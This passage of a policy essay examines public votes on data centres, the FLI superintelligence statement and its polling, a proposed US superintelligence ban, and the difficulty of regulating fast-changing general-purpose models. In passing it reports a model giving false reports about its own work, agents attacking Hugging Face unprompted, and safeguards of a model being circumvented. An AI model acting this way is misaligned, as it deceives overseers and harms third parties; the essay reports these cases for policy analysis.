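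Even the European panel's three months would be too long for decisions about individual models, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening an assembly before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may act quickly. A global assembly could decide in advance, for example, which test results should trigger a pause and what a developer would have to show before resuming. Governments could make those rules binding by adopting them in a treaty, since the assembly could not bind governments itself.

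## Data-centre ballots: binding public votes on AI infrastructure

Americans already cast binding votes on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, but they do not vote on the models themselves. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in dozens of towns decided whether companies could build data centres and on what terms.

A company can release a model from anywhere, but a data centre needs land, electricity and usually water in a particular place. American local governments control land use through zoning codes, which set out what owners may build where. Changing a code usually requires a public hearing, and in many places residents can force a vote by collecting enough signatures. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the November measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

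Some votes are only advisory, which Arnstein would have called consultation. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, 87% of voters opposed village support for a large data centre, but NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center development* notes that the village board does not have to follow the result.

### What voters decided

The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states and reports that voters favoured new limits in 40. Other counts reach 47, partly because some towns voted on several questions. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected each of four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular sites. Wilmington's four votes probably explain how 18 Ohio communities produced the 21 restrictions reported in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

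The most common limit was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not the huge ones that AI companies want. Critics say the cap has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure. Other towns adopted moratoria, some as short as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

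| Place | What the measure does | Share in favour | The project behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | bans centres above 25 megawatts | 80% | under construction, now in court |
| Piqua, Ohio | bans centres above 25 megawatts | about two-thirds | effect on Meta's $1 billion centre unclear |
| Urbana, Ohio | bans centres above 7.5 megawatts | 76% | developer was already suing the city |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | requires voters' approval for projects above $450 million at a former car factory | 63% | city had already let the deal lapse |
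| Harwood, North Dakota | would have required hearings for large industrial projects | about 25% | construction continues |

Janesville's rule resembles approval before release, because a project can't go ahead unless the developer persuades a majority of voters. But voters apply no standard of proof, and they can reject a good project or accept a bad one without giving a reason. PJ Media's *GM Left Janesville, but Voters Want a Say in What Comes Next* (2026) reports that city staff warned the extra vote could put off large investors.

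Harwood, a town of about 800 people, rejected one of the mildest measures on any ballot. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against it. A councillor warned that the developer might detach its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. Michael Swartz, who led the petition, also blamed the town's description of the measure on the ballot, saying that after reading it "even I would've voted no".

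### Trenton's 25-megawatt limit

Trenton is a city of about 14,000 people in south-west Ohio. In March 2025 its planning commission changed the zoning code to allow data centres, at the request of Prologis, a property company that had agreed to buy 141 acres of industrial land from the city (WCPO's *1 million-square-foot data center proposed across 141 acres in Trenton*). That December the city issued a zoning certificate for the company's 250-megawatt centre. Amazon wanted to build another, of about 1,000 megawatts, on 600 acres of farmland that Trenton hoped to annex from two neighbouring townships.

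In July 2026 five residents of a southwest Ohio city submitted a petition to ban data centres above 25 megawatts by amending the city charter. They needed signatures from 10% of "electors", which they took to mean the 1,277 people who had voted in the previous election. By that count they needed 128 signatures, and they had 336 valid ones. The council voted 4–3 to reject the petition, arguing that "electors" meant all 8,197 registered voters, so 820 signatures were needed. The Ohio Supreme Court sided with the residents on 1 September, according to WVXU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

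The residents had $3,800 for their campaign. Their opponents, whose funders included Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, went door to door and ran advertisements about lost economic opportunities. The council proposed financial benefits for residents that would take effect only if they voted against the ban, but dropped the idea in October. The ban passed with 80% of the vote.

Prologis sued the city in federal court on 12 November. It claims a vested right, which allows a developer who has permission to build and has spent money relying on it to continue even if the rules change. Prologis says it has spent $42.3 million. The residents' lawyers argue that the charter overrides the zoning code, and want the city to revoke the certificate. A zoning lawyer interviewed for WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026) thought Ohio law clearly protected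 existing projects. No court had yet ruled, and construction was continuing.

The city promised to defend the ban, but the residents doubted that it would, because it had tried to keep the measure off the ballot. On 19 November they asked to join the case. They complained in their motion that "the foxes are in the hen house", according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026).

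Amazon's project was less advanced, so the vote was a more serious obstacle to it. But WVXU's *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center. What's next?* (2026) explains that the company could still apply to build on the same farmland under the townships' rules. One township has its own zoning code and a 12-month moratorium. The county handles zoning for the other, and its moratorium expires in December. If Amazon built there under township rules, Trenton's voters would have no say over a centre just outside their city. The township residents closest to the site had no vote on Trenton's ban.

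### What a developer must show to get a permit

A zoning code can put the burden of proof on the developer or on the project's opponents. If data centres are a permitted use, a developer who meets the written requirements can normally build, and opponents have to find a rule that the project breaks. If they are a conditional use, the developer ordinarily has to show at a hearing that the project meets further conditions, and officials can attach terms or refuse permission.

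In 2025 Wezlynn Davis, a trustee of Jerome Township, Ohio, wanted to move data centres from the first category to the second. People living near two Amazon centres had complained of an "industrial buzz". Davis conceded in WVXU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* (2025) that the noise might be within the limits but called it intolerable for residents. Legal limits did not settle the residents' complaint, or that of the power plant's neighbours whom Kriebel and colleagues described.

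Amazon's open house near Trenton in October, though not a permit hearing, shows the kind of evidence a developer can offer. WVXU's *An Amazon 'science fair' and quashed legislation* (2026) reports that the company told visitors its centre would use water for cooling only 3% of the year, and no more than 21 million gallons annually. That maximum averages about 58,000 gallons a day, below the limit in the Kansas measure. But if the centre used nearly all of it in the roughly 11 days that make up 3% of the year, it would need about 1.9 million gallons on each of those days. The local treatment plant produces 2 million gallons a day and can produce 6 million, so it could probably cope, although other customers may also use more water in hot weather. A hearing that covered only annual use would miss this possible peak in daily demand.

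Amazon's answer on electricity was also incomplete. It promised to pay for the substations and power lines serving the centre directly, but a gigawatt of new demand can raise electricity prices for everyone else. A representative compared the centre's noise to a refrigerator's, but the company did not say how many diesel generators it would install.

Residents of Wilmington proposed an ordinance that would have imposed firmer duties on developers. It covered noise and distance from homes, and required records of wastewater chemicals and generator use. The whole ordinance stayed off the ballot because it also let people sue over zoning violations, which the Ohio Supreme Court ruled was beyond the city's powers (WYSO's *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026)). Wilmington's voters could therefore reject particular sites in November but not decide what a developer must document.

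### What the exit polls measured

NBC's exit-poll figure of 56% counts voters who said "AI and data centers", taken together, were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. Voters worried about electricity bills, voters worried about human extinction and voters who wanted more data centres could all have given that answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the subject more narrowly, reporting that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters.

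A major factor also may not be the main one. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

CBS also asked voters about building a data centre in their own community, and large majorities were opposed, including most Republicans. People who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. This suggests the votes were partly about AI, but the poll can't show whether distrust of AI turned people against data centres or the reverse. In an earlier CBS poll, opposition came mainly from worries about the environment and resources, though more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it.

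The ballot results probably overstate national opposition, because campaigners are more likely to start a petition where a project has already angered people. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities, compared with the 75% to 80% of voters who backed limits in several Ohio towns.

### Does stopping a building make AI safer?

None of these measures required anyone to test a model. Barry Blankenship, who led the Trenton petition, cited low water pressure near data centres in Georgia and pollution from xAI's facility in Tennessee (The Marietta Times, 2026). Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she did not oppose AI in general (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). A megawatt limit also treats a centre that stores hospital records the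 same as one that trains a model capable of cyberattacks.

Local votes could still affect safety by slowing the growth of the computing capacity that developers need for training. So far the effect looks small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that. An earlier count by the tracking project Data Center Watch, cited in Ahmed's *Anti-data center vote in Wisconsin puts future AI projects on notice*, was much higher, with about 20 projects worth $98 billion blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. Neither count shows how much capacity AI developers lost permanently, because a company can often build somewhere else.

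Developers can also adapt to the limits. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under Trenton's cap. A shortage of data centres would slow careful and careless developers alike, and would favour companies that already have plenty of computing power. The National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable as new ones get harder to build.

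A town might instead use its leverage to require a safety case for the models a data centre will train. It would probably lose in court, since zoning powers concern land use, and Wilmington's residents failed with a far more modest addition. The town would also have nobody qualified to judge the safety case, and the developer could train a different model there a year later.

### Local control and national interests

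The case for these votes is strongest where officials shut residents out. In Harwood, construction began less than a month after residents learned of the project. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that Piqua's commissioners approved Meta's data centre through an emergency vote that let them skip the usual three readings, and that voters recalled three commissioners in November. Capital B describes the votes as part of a longer struggle by Black communities against industrial pollution. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80% of voters chose to restrict data centres.

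Binding votes also gave residents power that technology companies and their allies did not easily overcome by spending more. Data Center Resistance, a group on the residents' side, estimates that they outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

The main objection is that a town bears most of the costs of a data centre but receives few of the benefits. Suppose a centre costs each of a town's 14,000 residents $500 a year in noise, bills and lost farmland, and is worth $5 a year to each of 10 million people elsewhere. The town loses $7 million a year and everyone else gains $50 million, so the country is better off with the centre. But the residents have good reason to vote against it, and residents of any other town would have the same reason to reject one there. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, makes a version of this argument about national security, warning that America cannot lose such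 facilities to "our foreign adversaries" (Broadband Breakfast's *Wisconsin Town Votes to Restrict Tax Incentives for OpenAI Data Center* (2026)).

Compensation could solve the problem in principle. The people who gain in this example could pay every resident $1,000 a year and still be $36 million ahead. In practice, residents may distrust the developer's estimates of what they will lose, or see the money as a bribe. Thor Equities has offered the city of Urbana $50 million to settle the company's lawsuit and let the data centre go ahead. The city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps contesting the lawsuit and loses, so its council is choosing under pressure.

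The objection also applies when a town approves a data centre. If the models trained there endanger people everywhere, a town that welcomes it for the tax revenue imposes a risk on millions who had no vote. Harwood's voters had little reason to consider that risk, just as Trenton's had little reason to consider the benefits to distant users. Local votes are a reasonable way to decide on noise and farmland, but they leave out most of the people a frontier model could help or harm.

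A larger electorate would include more of those people. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centres above 25 megawatts. A ban would stop Amazon from avoiding Trenton's limit by building in the next township, but it would also overrule any Ohio town that wanted a data centre that large. Congress could directly reduce some of the burden on residents, and one House bill would make data centres pay in full for the energy and infrastructure they need. Residents would then have less reason to vote against a project because of their electricity bills, though they might still object to the noise.

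## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: safety and public consent as joint conditions

The voters who restricted data centres had binding power, but nobody had to show them that AI was safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised an appeal called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

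More than 800 experts and public figures had signed by the launch on 22 October, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By July 2026 FLI counted 71,390 signatures. The signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The list shows that the idea appeals to people across political divisions, but not how common the view is, because it records only those who agreed.

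The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" such tasks. A system that beat everyone at 80% of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but probably not the statement's.

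### What would count as scientific consensus

Under the statement, superintelligence would be banned by default, and anyone who wanted to build it would bear the burden of proof. The standard of proof is unusual because it depends on what scientists believe, whereas a drug company has to produce particular kinds of trial results. The statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or who would announce their agreement.

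Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Counting their opinions would give a say to people with a financial interest in lifting the ban, but excluding them would leave out much of the relevant knowledge.

Counting how many experts agree can also hide a large risk. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other ten put it at 20%. Although nine in ten agree that the risk is tiny, the average estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, more than twice the 1% cut-off in the release example. Lifting the ban would be reasonable only if the ten were probably wrong, which a survey can't show. A written assessment in which both groups had to defend their estimates would be more useful.

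The experts would also have to judge superintelligence before anyone was allowed to build it. A drug company can test a drug on patients before approval, but this ban covers development as well as release. The evidence would therefore have to come from weaker systems, and safeguards that work on those may fail on a stronger one.

Even the signatories disagree about how safe superintelligence must be. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to absolute safety, a standard nobody can prove has been met. Russell asks only for "adequate safety measures", a standard that a developer could in principle meet by showing that the risk was below a threshold.

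### What would count as public buy-in

A poll would be the cheapest way to measure public buy-in, but respondents may know little about the subject and bear no responsibility for the outcome. A vote in a legislature would be binding, though elected members answer to parties and donors as well as voters. A referendum would be more direct, but the United States has no national referendums. A citizens' assembly, such as the global one that Landemore and Tang propose, would have time to study the evidence but no power to bind governments.

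It also matters which countries have to agree. If only the developer's country had to, Americans could accept the risk on everyone's behalf. *The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signatory, gives this as a reason for signing, because without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. But if every country had to agree, one government could keep the ban in place forever. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, claimed that the institute had asked "humanity" and found that people considered the companies' plans unacceptable. The poll the institute released with the statement covered only American adults.

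Consent to superintelligence might also be hard to take back. Regulators can withdraw a drug, but people who changed their minds about a system more capable than themselves might have no way to remove it. This is a good reason to require a large majority that lasts for years.

### The poll published with the statement

The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description of "superhuman AI" that respondents read, which mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which may have made some of them more cautious.

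FLI's headline figure of 64% combines people who did not want superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who did not want it at all. Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from FLI, separates the two groups in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The difference matters because only the first group would change its mind if scientists agreed that superhuman AI was safe and controllable.

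| View of superhuman AI in the 2025 poll | Share of adults | Would they accept it once its safety was confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | no |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% | yes |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% | yes |
| Ambiguous | 16% | unclear |
| Remainder | about 4% | unclear |

If these people kept to their answers, between 50% and 70% would accept superintelligence once its safety was confirmed. Meeting the safety condition would therefore secure much of the public support that the second condition requires. But three in ten adults would still object, and the statement doesn't specify whether a majority of 55% or 65% would be "strong".

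Max Tegmark, FLI's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. That 95% includes about 11% who were content with normal business processes and everyone who was undecided.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. However, more respondents supported "regulation like software" than the pause, so at least 28% must have supported both, even though most software needs no proof of safety before sale. Respondents rated each approach separately, so the poll does not show which one they would choose.

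Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators when asked who should decide whether and how to develop such systems. Many apparently wanted the authorities to listen to experts more than they wanted a vote themselves.

### When only one condition holds

If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public refused it, the ban would continue. That makes sense if people have objections that safety research can't answer. In the 2025 poll, 65% thought the concentration of power in whoever created the technology was a good reason not to develop it. Even a superintelligence that its owner could control perfectly could make that owner far too powerful. But under a continued ban, people would go without the medicines and discoveries that superintelligence could have produced.

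The ban would also continue if the public wanted superintelligence but scientists still doubted its safety. This is easy to defend if "the public" means one country's voters, because they would be accepting a risk for everyone else. It is harder to defend if people around the world had knowingly accepted the risk, because the safety condition leaves scientists part of the value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

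The statement calls for a ban "not lifted before" both conditions hold. It doesn't require governments to lift the ban once the conditions are met.

### Later polls and the rivalry with China

Most of the 2026 polls asked about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how people feel about superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press–NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% considered AI bad for society, but half thought it was good for them personally. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

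Two polls from the same week in September show how much the wording matters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of the 2,064 adults in Politico's poll wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults and found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people preferred to slow it down. The results are compatible, because a pause can be temporary and some people who would accept one may prefer a slowdown. But a campaigner could cite the first poll as support for a ban, and an AI company could cite the second as opposition to one.

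The polling on competition with China is mixed too. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, and 63% thought regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that the pollsters worded the argument "better us than China" in five ways, and that most respondents rejected every version. In the 2025 poll, however, 59% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. At least 23% must have held that view and also wanted development to wait for proof of safety or never happen.

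By September 2026, CBS found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The following month, about 8 in 10 adults told AP–NORC that the government should treat human control of AI as extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Many people seem to want the country both to slow down and to stay ahead, but a government might have to choose between the two.

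Comparing these polls can't show how much mentioning China changes people's views, because the polls used different samples, dates and questions. Pollsters could find out by asking half of a sample about a ban on its own and the other half about a ban that might let China take the lead. They could test the effect of mentioning lost medical advances in the same way.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

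On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced "forthcoming legislation" to ban superintelligence in the United States (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They presented the text of the "as-yet unnumbered" bill on 23 September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). By November they had introduced it and it was still in committee (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). It will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

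The definition changed in those three weeks. The earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). If he was right, the ban could have covered a product already on sale. The later version, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

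The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Companies would then need a federal charter, have to submit their plans before development, and need approval to release an advanced model. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to surrender their technology to be destroyed.

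A pause that depends on staffing has no fixed end. A president who refused to appoint officials could prolong it indefinitely, and slow Senate confirmations could extend it by months.

Unlike the FLI statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence. Scientists would advise the department, but the sponsors' summary describes no role for the public beyond electing Congress. In one respect the "permanent" ban would be easier to end than the statement's, because a later Congress and president could repeal it without scientific consensus or a referendum.

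Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the then-Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

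### Objections and replies

Trump may have meant something different by the word. In the same speech he ordered federal documents to call all AI "super intelligence", so pollsters and lawmakers now have to say which meaning they intend. A more serious problem with the target is that developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. The bill partly addresses this by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a model's ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Regulators could test for these before a system became superintelligent.

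However, some existing models may already have these characteristics. A strict regulator might, for example, treat GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports about its own work as deception. Casar promised that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but that would depend on how the department interpreted the list.

The statement includes no plan for enforcing a ban or verifying compliance. FLI describes the statement's purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and thezvi argues in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that it doesn't need to propose a concrete policy. That is a fair defence of an open letter, but legislators can't draft a bill from the statement alone.

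The bill would give American regulators full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, but no such access in China. Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty" and argues that an American pause would also slow China, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, told the same conference that it was "extremely naive" to expect China to follow (MeriTalk). If Casar is right about how Chinese developers train their models, a pause would probably slow them while they were behind. They could still catch up and overtake American developers, so the pause would allow time for a treaty but could not replace one.

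Critics can also object that nobody may ever meet the conditions, which would make the ban permanent. Russell replied that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reply addresses the safety condition but overlooks public consent, which a developer would still need after taking adequate safety measures. Nor does his reply apply to the Sanders–Casar bill, which bans superintelligence however safe it is.

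Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the ban proposed in the Sanders-Casar bill a "profound mistake" that could deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices (ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026)). Several signatories of the FLI statement had already argued that controllable tools built for particular problems could provide most of these benefits. This may be true of a tool that predicts how a drug will behave, but nobody knows how many discoveries would require something more general. The argument also supports the statement better than the bill, because the statement covers only superintelligence. Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs and would not pause all AI, but his bill would halt development of the most advanced general-purpose models,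 which medical researchers may also want to use.

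## Why speed and general use make both tools hard to apply

Lawmakers who require proof of safety before release usually have in mind finished products that have a known purpose and can do little harm until they go on sale. Members of a citizens' assembly need to see the evidence and have time to discuss it. Frontier models change quickly, have no fixed purpose and can do harm before release, and some of the evidence about them has to stay secret.

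### Safe for which purpose?

Meeting a burden of proof usually means showing that a product is safe for a particular purpose. *Safeguarding AI* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that companies hold back generative AI systems until they are "proven safe and effective for their intended use". A general-purpose model has no fixed list of intended uses, which is also a problem for the proposals to copy drug law.

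A regulator that had tested every current use of a model would have to start again when someone gave it a new tool. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI found that scaffolding, the software and tools built around a model, can give it dangerous abilities such as deception and hacking. Extra training costing as little as $200 can also remove a model's safeguards. A model with 20 optional tools can run with 2²⁰ (just over a million) different combinations of them. Testers could test all 190 pairs, but they would miss a danger that needs three tools at once.

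A judgement of safety also needs a comparison. The government halted Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 after reports that Amazon researchers had got round its safeguards and made it do cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point. This is a reasonable defence, because blocking one model achieves little while others with the same abilities stay on sale. But if regulators ask only whether each model adds much to the existing danger, the level of danger they accept can keep rising. If they allowed each new leading model to be 10% more dangerous than the last, and a new one appeared every seven weeks, roughly the recent pace, the accepted level would double in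 about a year.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

One response is to regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes this view in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), which argues that precautionary risk rules suit language models badly. A regulator of medical software can define a wrong diagnosis and count how many occur. A hospital using the software knows its patients, but the developer of the underlying model may not even know that the hospital is a customer.

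Rules about how a model may be used work only on people who declare what they are doing, which criminals don't do. The rules also don't cover a model that acts on its own initiative. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody was using them for that purpose. A hospital that finds a fault in its software may also be unable to fix the model the software is built on.

Laws written for finished AI systems or specific uses can fit general-purpose models badly. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" for finished systems, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that legislators did not adapt the definition when they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the definition's four categories, which include deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, only serious harm to property or the environment plausibly covers the Hugging Face break-in. Export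 controls were similarly hard to apply to Fable 5. They normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, but American officials named no prohibited use and barred all foreign nationals from the whole model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Lawmakers can divide the burden of proof between a model's developer and the companies that sell products built on it, as the EU roughly does. The developer would have to address dangers that depend little on context, such as help with weapons or a loss of control. The seller of a hiring tool or a diagnostic program would have to show that it works fairly and accurately. Some dangers would still not belong clearly to either party. Whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users, for example, depends on both the model's abilities and how a company presents the chatbot.

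### A new leader every seven weeks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The table compares these leads with how long some of the procedures in earlier sections take.

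| Procedure | Length | New leading models in that time, at one every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency review under the American AI Security Act | 30 to 60 days | about 1 |
| EU citizens' panel of 2026 | three months | about 2 |
| Median FDA approval of a standard new drug in 2001 | 14 months | about 9 |
| Wait for most duties under the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | about 11 |
| Preemption of state laws in the House draft of June 2026 | three years | about 22 |
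| Charter under Jayapal's framework | ten years | about 75 |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. The Decoder notes that the steps between leading models have become smaller, and a regulator doesn't have to repeat its review of one company's model because a rival has overtaken it. But individual developers are moving at a similar pace. Epoch AI's list of release dates shows that OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with four versions in between, or about one every seven weeks. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5 for a 14-month review on its release date, approval would have come in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

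Nobody in Congress has proposed a 14-month review of AI models. A review of 30 to 60 days is more realistic for AI than for medicine because testers can run a model thousands of times in a day, whereas drug reviewers have to read the results of trials on thousands of patients. However, the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that rushing a review is risky.

Slow legislation may be harder to fix than slow reviews. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a three-year preemption clause because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Legislators can reduce the delay by writing the general duty into law and letting a regulator update the tests and thresholds, but this would give unelected officials many of the decisions about acceptable risk.

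### Proof that has to be renewed

Under an expiring licence, the developer must prove safety again after a set period. Clymer and colleagues already define acceptable risk over the period for which a developer has permission, so a safety case could have an end date. After that date, the default would again be to withhold the model. The EU AI Act sets expiry dates on certificates for the few high-risk systems that need an outside assessor, but these certificates can last four years or more, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete.

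Shorter licences mean more work for the regulator. If each licence lasted six months and developers kept each model on sale for 18 months, every model would need three reviews instead of one. Refusing a renewal would also be harder than refusing a first licence, because by then millions of people might depend on the model. Officials might approve renewals almost automatically to avoid disrupting those users.

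A regulator can instead require a new review whenever a model changes significantly, but someone has to decide which changes count. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the developer decides what is material. The European Commission has suggested that a company modifying someone else's model should generally take on the developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. That test is clear and measurable, but it misses both the $200 of training that removes a model's safeguards and giving the model a new tool, which requires no training. Better triggers might include a jump in the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, or permission for it to work unattended for longer.

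The FDA can authorise changes to AI medical devices in advance, under a process Congress wrote into law in 2022. For example, a company applying to sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from new scanners, and assesses their risks. It also explains how the company will test each new version and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any update that follows it without applying again. If an update fails the test, the company can't release it, and hospitals keep using the version they have.

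A frontier developer could agree on a similar plan with a regulator. The plan might let the developer release updates as long as scores on tests of biological and cyber abilities stayed below set limits, the model refused harmful requests at least as often as before, and the update added no new kind of tool. Any other change would need a new review. The developer would keep the burden of proof without having to wait for an official every seven weeks.

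The plan for a medical device can't change its intended use, so the device's risks are fairly predictable. But a general model may gain an ability that nobody thought to put in the plan. Developers might also learn to pass a fixed test without making their models any safer, so the regulator would need questions they hadn't seen.

### Standing citizens' panels

The public could also prepare for decisions in advance. The German-speaking community in eastern Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 randomly selected people, who serve for 18 months, chooses the subjects and follows up on the results. For each subject, it convenes a separate assembly, also randomly selected, which usually meets over several weekends. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the participants and give reasons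 if it rejects one.

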